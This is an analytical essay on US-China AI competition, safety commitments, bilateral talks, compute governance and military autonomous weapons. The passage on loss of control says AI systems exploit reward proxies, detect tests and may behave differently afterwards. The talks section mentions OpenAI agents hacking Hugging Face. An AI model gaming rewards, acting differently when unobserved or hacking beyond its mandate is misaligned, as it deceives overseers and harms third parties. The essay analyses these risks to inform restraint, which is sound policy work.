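In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. In July China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to keep up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and have a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030. It also asked for AI laws, ethical standards and a system for assessing safety.

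Washington soon adopted similar language. In 2021 a congressionally created national security commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. In November 2024 another congressional body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had given little evidence that China was racing to AGI. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, since Germany gave up its bomb project in 1942, just as the American one was becoming large.

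The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. It compared the contest to the space race and told agencies to remove rules that hold back AI. It also asked them to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where to spend federal money. But it kept some precautions, such as research on how AI systems work internally and tests of whether frontier models could help people make weapons.

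Three days later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for governing AI worldwide and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main forum for this work, a position a foreign ministry spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A country that is behind in AI but has many partners at the UN would prefer that arrangement whether or not it would accept limits on its own most advanced models, so the plan is weak evidence that China would accept them.

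### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The two countries compete over AI, but a government can want the world's best AI industry without expecting to build a machine that would let it dominate everyone else. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks some of them believe the story and others may be inflating the threat.

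Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, largely agree. They see little public sign that China's leaders talk or act as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first, and they do not see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and would profit from the policies they recommend. Even the American government has not raced consistently, since it agreed to sell China powerful Nvidia chips.

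In August 2025 China's State Council set targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and everyday products. This domestic policy also suggests that the government does not expect superintelligence to decide everything within a few years. If it did, it would have less reason to care how many factories were using ordinary AI by 2030.

Some evidence points the other way. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his was working towards superintelligence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers not to visit the United States, which looks like an early form of the secrecy that Rendall and colleagues found missing. Chinese state media and commentators have also spoken of a global AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).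 They said that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, though the gains they had in mind were diplomatic. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South.

Public silence proves little by itself, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. But a secret project to build superintelligence would need a vast number of advanced chips, and Chinese companies already complain that they have too few. The evidence therefore favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of the Chinese government, though not of every Chinese company. This conclusion could quickly become outdated, because the government could change its mind and take over laboratories already close to the frontier.

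In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. American laboratories had stronger unreleased models, so the real gap was probably larger than public comparisons showed. A gap of this size is small enough for American politicians to warn that China might overtake the United States, whatever China's leaders intend.

### Whether a lead would pay for safety

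Leopold Aschenbrenner took the danger of superintelligence seriously in his 2024 case for racing. Developers may need extra time to make sure that such a system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intend, and they may need it just when progress is fastest. Aschenbrenner argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. American developers could stop for six months and still be well ahead if their lead were two years, but not if it were two months. The United States could then use its strength to make China accept an international safety regime.

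Rendall and colleagues find several weaknesses in this plan. It assumes that China would not use force to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence. Washington would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its terms, or disarm it without intolerable losses. Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but an American monopoly might let someone in Washington create such a dictatorship. The plan also works only if the American government wants to use its lead to improve safety. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it cares whether superintelligence would be aligned.

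Another difficulty is that a country can use each month of its lead only once. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years could be militarily decisive. If the United States had a one-year lead and spent six months of it on alignment, only six months would remain for the military advantage that was supposed to persuade China to negotiate. A lead of a few months would hardly be enough for either purpose. Washington would also not know exactly how far ahead it was, because AI capabilities are much harder to measure than missile stockpiles, and this uncertainty would make it reluctant to give up any of its lead.

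Rendall and colleagues think a race could end badly for the United States in three ways: China might win, the race might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of the AI they had built.

The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. If neither government can measure the other's AI, both may believe they would win a confrontation. One might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer networks. Fear of a sudden shift in power could also make a government act early. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race would add to the already high risk of war there.

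Loss of control has no close parallel in earlier arms races. Developers train AI systems with rewards that only roughly represent what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Frontier models can also often detect when someone is testing them, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. Racing would leave less time to solve these problems and would encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. The least careful developer might also decide the outcome for everybody. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the people behind several dismissed safety concerns.

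In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the decisive advantage the United States hopes to gain from superintelligence is also a reason not to race for it, because it gives China a strong motive to attack before the system exists. A system powerful enough to defeat China might also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control, or to let a small group overthrow American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer cooperation and that their real problem is a lack of trust.

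The argument about a Chinese attack works only if China's leaders expect superintelligence to be decisive. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, and they point out that governments may dismiss the idea of decisive superintelligence as science fiction. The United States might therefore reach superintelligence before China took the threat seriously. But it would still face the other two dangers, and official calls for a new Manhattan Project make China less likely to remain unconcerned.

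In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much the winner would gain. They argue that spies might soon copy the winner's system, and they doubt that even a large lead would let one nuclear power dominate another. They think cooperation, perhaps with some carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits of winning at much lower risk. This is a good argument against starting a race. It is less helpful to a government whose rival has refused to cooperate, because that government still has to decide how far behind it can safely fall.

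### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. If several countries reasoned this way, they write, the result would be "global Russian roulette". In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose that rivals deter one another from bidding for dominance. A state that saw such a bid under way would sabotage it, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Each government would expect its own bid to be sabotaged, so none would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that the great powers are already in something like this position. To reduce the risk of a wider war, they suggest building large data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how an escalation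 would proceed.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a major AI project for long. Bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power on its own territory, and the rival might not believe a leader who threatened to do this over a computer program. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most willing to take the risk if its rival's AI had evidently begun to improve itself rapidly.

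That condition is hard to meet. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of a response to an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when its data centres may look the same from the outside as they did a month earlier. A government may be too late if it waits for proof, but acting on suspicion may start a war over an ordinary product. Intelligence good enough to solve this problem could also help to verify an agreement, which would be much safer than sabotage.

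### What rivalry has done to safety commitments

Anthropic, an American company whose founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety, promised in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense to commit to this alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also complained that governments had been slow to act and tests of dangerous capabilities were too imprecise to show when it should stop. It kept a much narrower promise, to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

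Anthropic withdrew a specific commitment and gave competition as a main reason, which is some of the clearest evidence that competition weakens restraint. The company used the race argument, but about competition mostly between companies rather than states. Its closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, are American, and it would have faced the same problem if China had had no AI industry. Rivalry with China still matters to Anthropic's leaders. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2024 essay that democracies should use AI to gain a lasting advantage over authoritarian states and then negotiate from strength, a plan similar to Aschenbrenner's.

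In November 2026 more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

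Anthropic's six-week delay is a small but real case of unilateral restraint by a company in a race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities across the field by only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. A low figure is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, and so did the work of every other laboratory. Anthropic still gets six weeks to improve its own precautions, which could matter a great deal if its next model is dangerous.

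A law requiring every American developer to pause would remove most of the disadvantage of pausing alone. Rivalry with China would then limit how long the pause could last. If Chinese models were three to six months behind, the United States would lose between a quarter and a half of its lead in a six-week pause. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers have reportedly relied on distilling American models and would have no new ones to copy during a pause. Competition between companies explains why no laboratory stops for long by itself, but not why the American government has not made them all stop together.

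U.S. officials often give China as the reason for not restricting AI. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. In December 2025, in an order against state AI laws, he wrote that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. In September 2026 he played down calls for a slowdown, writing, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That month, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

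These statements fit the thesis that rivalry weakens restraint, since a president gave rivalry as his reason for refusing a limit. But they are all public statements, and the administration had other motives. It has cut regulation in many fields where China is not a serious competitor, and AI companies have lobbied hard for fewer rules.

The argument that regulation would help China has not always succeeded. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

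China is also more regulated than the argument implies. Since 2023, companies there have had to register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them. These rules mainly control political content, so they offer little protection against losing control of AI. But China's experience shows that a government can make developers wait for approval and still have laboratories only months behind the leaders.

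### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI but announced no agreement. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Formal talks did not resume until that September, when officials discussed AI as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

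Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the American account, both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept the ordinary term.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but neither government has said publicly which incidents it would have to report or what it would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear from the published terms whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about such an incident.

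Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, quickly set limits on the talks. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, he supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios objected to international authority in general, so his objection would apply equally to a plan from Brussels or Beijing. His position leaves room for a deal between two governments, but probably not for an international agency with its own inspectors.

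The two sides put off the details until a second meeting, planned for November. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account that belongs to China's state broadcaster, described the likely agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). Officials would try to agree on what counts as a serious risk or a serious loss of control. They would also have to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one fails to. China wanted more countries to have a voice in the discussion, which is close to what Kratsios had ruled out.

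In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce its risks. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Rendall and colleagues recommend something similar, arguing that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods may be harder, because a technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful, and a detailed test can show a rival what the model can do.

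There is no public sign that the November meeting took place. Despite its title, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) describes only Bessent's speech. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese account does not mention a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next"), published by Caixin, described the meeting as still to come. Abiri wanted the two governments to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Officials may have met privately, but neither government had announced any result by early December.

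In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Relations were otherwise warm, and the leaders, meeting for the third time that year, expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) thought farm trade would be much easier to settle than AI or chips.

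Xi's position requires little of China for now, because a country that is behind gains from any limit that slows the leader, and Xi has not said whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Trump could have found out by proposing a specific limit that both countries could verify. As with the hydrogen bomb and MIRVs, the leading country made no such offer, so nobody knows how its rival would have answered.

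### How long governments can still restrain AI

Even if both governments later decide that AI has become too dangerous, they may no longer be able to stop it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose that ability. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. But the analysis should also interest people who only want the option of a halt, or who want to slow AI down or make developers use particular safety techniques, because governments would need much the same means of monitoring for all of these.

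Barnett starts from a possible agreement that would ban training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Governments would gather all large groups of AI chips into data centres that they could monitor, track every new chip, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could keep using existing models unless they were catastrophically dangerous.

Such an agreement has to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model, because training is much easier to control than use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The finished model's weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers make many copies during training, and nobody knows how a country that had deleted them all could prove it to a rival.

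More efficient training methods would also weaken the agreement over time. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, it would take about 400 after five years at the slower rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the faster rate. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from space, but a developer could hide 30 chips in a back room.

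Barnett lists fifteen developments that could rule out restraint or make it much more difficult, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training; new methods that need far less computing power for training; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release or theft; the release of AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |
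| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; chip factories spread to more countries; developers learn to train large models across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; a war between the United States and China, or a world with more independent powers |
| Possible | Developers find ways to deceive the monitoring system; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |

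Governments could still overcome most of the political obstacles later. A state that refuses inspections today can accept them next year, as the Soviet Union eventually did for nuclear missiles. But the technical changes are mostly permanent or nearly so. Chips continue to spread and training methods continue to improve while governments argue, so rivalry could do lasting damage even if it only delays an agreement.

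Barnett gives no date by which governments must act, because nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers cannot say in advance what a model will be able to do once it is trained, or how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett therefore advises governments to prepare early, while it is relatively cheap, by finding out where existing chips are, developing ways to monitor them, and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

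Barnett recommends keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on chipmaking machines, but in the current rivalry such controls also push China to build its own chips. The controls would be more useful if the United States and China used the resulting delay to agree on inspections.

Other steps would not require either country to slow down. Washington and Beijing could tell each other where their largest data centres are and report on the progress of their most advanced models. They would give away little by confirming locations that satellites can already find. Information about unreleased models is far more sensitive, but it would also give each government a much better idea of whether the other was approaching a dangerous threshold.

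## Military AI and autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

United Nations guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A simpler test, from The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, is whether a person has to authorise each attack separately. If nobody does, a soldier can launch the weapon and choose where it searches without knowing what it will hit. One such weapon, Israel's Harpy drone, dates from the 1990s. It circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on, and China was an early buyer.

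Most military AI does support work, such as sorting satellite pictures, planning fuel deliveries or suggesting targets to an officer, and is not itself a weapon. But an officer who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may have little influence over them, so advice and autonomy are harder to distinguish in practice than in theory.

### Why speed pushes people out of decisions

A ship's radar can detect a missile that skims the waves only when it is about 30 kilometres away. At the speed of sound the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, and at three times that speed in about 30. If an officer needs 10 seconds to check each target and approve a shot, the ship can shoot at only three of the faster missiles before a fourth gets through. For this reason, American warships have since 1980 carried guns that can track and shoot at missiles automatically once the crew switches them on.

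Jamming creates a similar pressure toward autonomy. Pilots steer small attack drones by video, which an enemy can cut off by jamming the radio link. A drone that can find the target by itself no longer needs the link. In Ukraine, both sides have added software that steers drones over the last few hundred metres to the target.

These pressures can turn into a race if each side expects the other to give in to them. Some Chinese military writers predict a battlefield "singularity", after which people will think too slowly to keep up with fighting between machines. A commander who believes this has a reason to hand decisions to machines before the enemy does. If the only danger is that the slower force loses, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. If fast machines could also start a war that neither government wanted, that shared danger might make it a stag hunt instead.

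Automation has already caused deadly mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The crews had very little time to question the computer's identifications.

Speed matters much less when the target is a building, or a person who will still be there in ten minutes. A treaty could therefore allow automatic defences against missiles but forbid machines that target people, which is the ban the campaign group Stop Killer Robots most wants.

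### The talks in Geneva

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, asked states to stop developing lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to discuss the subject. The 1980 convention restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. But they decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block a proposal. They last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

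The talks began informally in 2014, and a formal group of experts took over in 2017. Two years later its members endorsed eleven nonbinding principles, including one that people remain responsible for the use of weapons. Frustrated by the slow progress, Austria and other countries took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions are not binding.

| Year | What the resolution asked for | For, against, abstaining | United States | Russia | China |
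|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 152, 4, 11 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166, 3, 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Did not vote against |
| 2026 (committee vote) | Negotiations on an agreement | 163, 5, 9 | Against | Against | Did not vote against |

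The lists of opponents and abstainers for the first two votes come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Action on Treaty* (2024) and *Killer Robots: UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The 2026 figures come from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper, it said talks on these weapons should balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States also considers existing law sufficient and prefers voluntary guidelines. It proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The Red Cross replies that existing law does not adequately address the particular risks of these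 weapons.

In 2018 China told the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started and that could learn to exceed their makers' expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

The American vote changed between 2024 and 2025, after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. The resolutions had become more demanding, but this only partly explains the change, because the United States also opposed a resolution that committed it only to talking. In December 2025 the Assembly voted, by 167 to 5, to hold informal exchanges on military AI in general, and the United Nations lists the United States and Russia among the five opponents. The new administration's general dislike of international rules explains the American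 change better than rivalry does, since neither Russia nor China had made a sudden leap in 2025.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

In September 2026, experts in Geneva agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Critics said the United States and Russia had weakened the text. The convention's members met again in November to decide whether to start negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year, while the Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer proposed finishing one by 2028. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

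*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks how the wording changed over the week. It was written for the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for such rules, but the successive drafts clearly show the retreat.

| Time | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
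| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or merely "consider and formulate" either a protocol or some other "instrument" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions |

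According to reports, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its chief delegate claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The experts now have two years to write a text. States will decide only after that whether to make it binding, and each will still have a veto. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

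The United States and Russia, though rivals, did the most to weaken the text. Both expected autonomous weapons to be useful and preferred no rule to one that would restrict them both. This does not quite fit the prisoner's dilemma, because neither government has shown that it would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatize the weapons, but it would not bind the states most likely to build them.

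### The summits on responsible military AI

A separate series of summits has tried to get armed forces to agree on good practice without a treaty. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China were among about 60 countries that endorsed a general call for responsible use. The United States also endorsed the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's principles on human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China signed. The organisers had not invited Russia to the first two summits.

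In Spain, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. The Netherlands still signed the principles, as did Ukraine, which was at war and had the most to fear from falling behind. They could do so partly because the principles were voluntary and did not rule out any weapon.

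### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, sent senior Pentagon officials a memo setting out a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It aimed to make the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without saying what he meant by alignment.

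| Subject | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| Projects | Seven fast projects, with first demonstrations within six months; one develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Commercial models | The newest models in service within 30 days of their public release |
| Contracts | Terms that allow "any lawful use" of AI services, within 180 days |
| Internal rules | A monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law |
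| Exercises | A funding review for those that make no meaningful use of AI |

Hegseth included testing and certification among the possible "blockers" that officials should eliminate if they slowed experiments. The measures of success he ordered cover speed, usage, effect on missions and what he called the objectivity of models, but not errors or accidents. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive is department policy, not law, so the new board could presumably waive parts of it.

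The argument for hurrying is reasonable. AI models improve so quickly that a department that takes two years to buy one will always be using an obsolete one, and newer models are often more reliable. Soldiers can also die because better equipment arrived late. But Hegseth compared the risks of delay and haste in general, before anyone had tested the systems. A model that misfiles an invoice does far less harm than one that mistakes an airliner for a bomber. Thirty days also leave little time to find out how a new model behaves in combat. Hegseth named neither China nor Russia and gave no evidence of how fast any adversary was moving.

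The demand for "any lawful use" soon led to a dispute with one supplier, Anthropic, which refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In late February Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately. Anthropic's refusal did little to limit the department because a competitor was ready to replace the company.

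GenAI.mil, a service that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models, is the clearest sign of how fast use has grown. It opened in December 2025, and about two months later the department reported more than a million users out of a workforce of three million. Most of this use is probably office work, however, so the number of users is weak evidence of how often AI helps to choose targets.

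### What China and Russia are building

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and its armed forces have been preparing for it since. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, they displayed uncrewed aircraft meant to fly beside fighters, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Purchasing records are more useful evidence than a parade, which shows little about what works. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 that the Chinese armed forces published for part of 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and equipment maintenance. The researchers estimated that China was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on military AI, about as much as the Pentagon by a comparable count.

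Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Russia has far less computing power and private investment than the United States or China, so its most important military AI is cheap and small. Ukrainian intelligence officers who examined a Russian attack drone called the V2U in 2025 reported that it could search for and select targets by itself, using a Chinese-made computer built around an American Nvidia chip. This account comes from Russia's enemy, but if it is right, export controls on advanced chips will not stop such weapons, because the chip in a drone is hundreds of times weaker than those the controls are meant to keep out of China.

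It is hard to establish how far any army has gone towards full autonomy. The Straits Times reports that fighters in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East have used semi-autonomous AI weapons, and mentions media accounts of fully autonomous ones in Ukraine. According to ABC News, activists say drones that can choose and strike targets on their own have appeared in a few places but are not yet widespread.

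### Whether this is an arms race

Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI did not justify the phrase "AI arms race", which Hegseth's memo later used. Scharre used Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivalry pushes up both sides' military spending by more than 10 percent a year after inflation. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget.

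Total military spending still does not meet the test for either the United States or China. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, American spending grew by 5.7 percent after inflation in 2024 and Chinese spending by 7 percent. Russian spending grew by 38 percent, but mostly to pay for the war in Ukraine.

Spending on AI and autonomy alone gives a different result. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 percent of its total request. That is growth of about 18 percent a year from Scharre's $5 billion, or roughly 13 percent after inflation, which would pass Wallace's threshold. The comparison is rough because the newer figure includes the drones themselves, while the older one covers research. It also covers only the United States. China publishes no total for military AI, and the Georgetown estimate is for a single year,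 so nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether China's spending is growing at a similar rate.

The United States and China are in a technology race in military AI because each hopes to gain a lasting advantage by fielding it first. They may also be in an arms race, but the figures are not enough to confirm that. The distinction matters for restraint because the usual remedy for an arms race, a cap on spending or weapon numbers, would have little effect on software that an army can copy for free.

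### Great-power rivalry and the war in Ukraine

Some of the pressure to build these weapons comes from outside great-power competition. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine all conflicts except those between great powers, from civil wars to wars between a great power and a weaker state, which would include Russia's war in Ukraine. They argue that such wars accelerate military AI by showing what works and spreading the knowledge. They say China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. Armed groups learn too, and drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though Kempkey and colleagues point out that this growth came before reports of cartel members seeking drone training in Ukraine.

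They also suggest that the urgent need for weapons in a war could push an army to use AI it cannot fully control. They consider this their most speculative argument. It depends on how much safety slows a system down, and soldiers themselves have strong reasons to want weapons that behave predictably. The paper gives no estimate of the risk from great-power conflict, so it cannot show which kind of conflict matters more.

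General Assembly votes are some evidence that the war has weakened support for restraint. In 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained on the resolution about autonomous weapons, though none of them had opposed or abstained on the previous year's resolution. All six are close to Russia, and none is a great power. Some may have objected to the procedure, since the 2024 resolution added talks in New York to those in Geneva, but countries that feel threatened have an obvious reason to keep a promising weapon.

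The great powers were already competing over military AI before the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Pentagon's third "offset" strategy of 2014 relied on autonomous systems, and Putin's remark and China's white paper also came before the invasion. The war changed what the great powers wanted to buy. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its stated purpose was to offset China's advantage in numbers, but the evidence that cheap drones could do this came from Ukraine. It had delivered only hundreds of systems by the deadline.

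If the war in Ukraine ended, armies would lose their best place to test these weapons, and development would probably slow down. The American and Chinese programmes would continue, because they began for other reasons. If the rivalry between the United States and China ended and the war went on, Ukraine and Russia would still want drones that resist jamming, but there would be much less money for robotic aircraft and submarines.

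### The understanding between Trump and Xi

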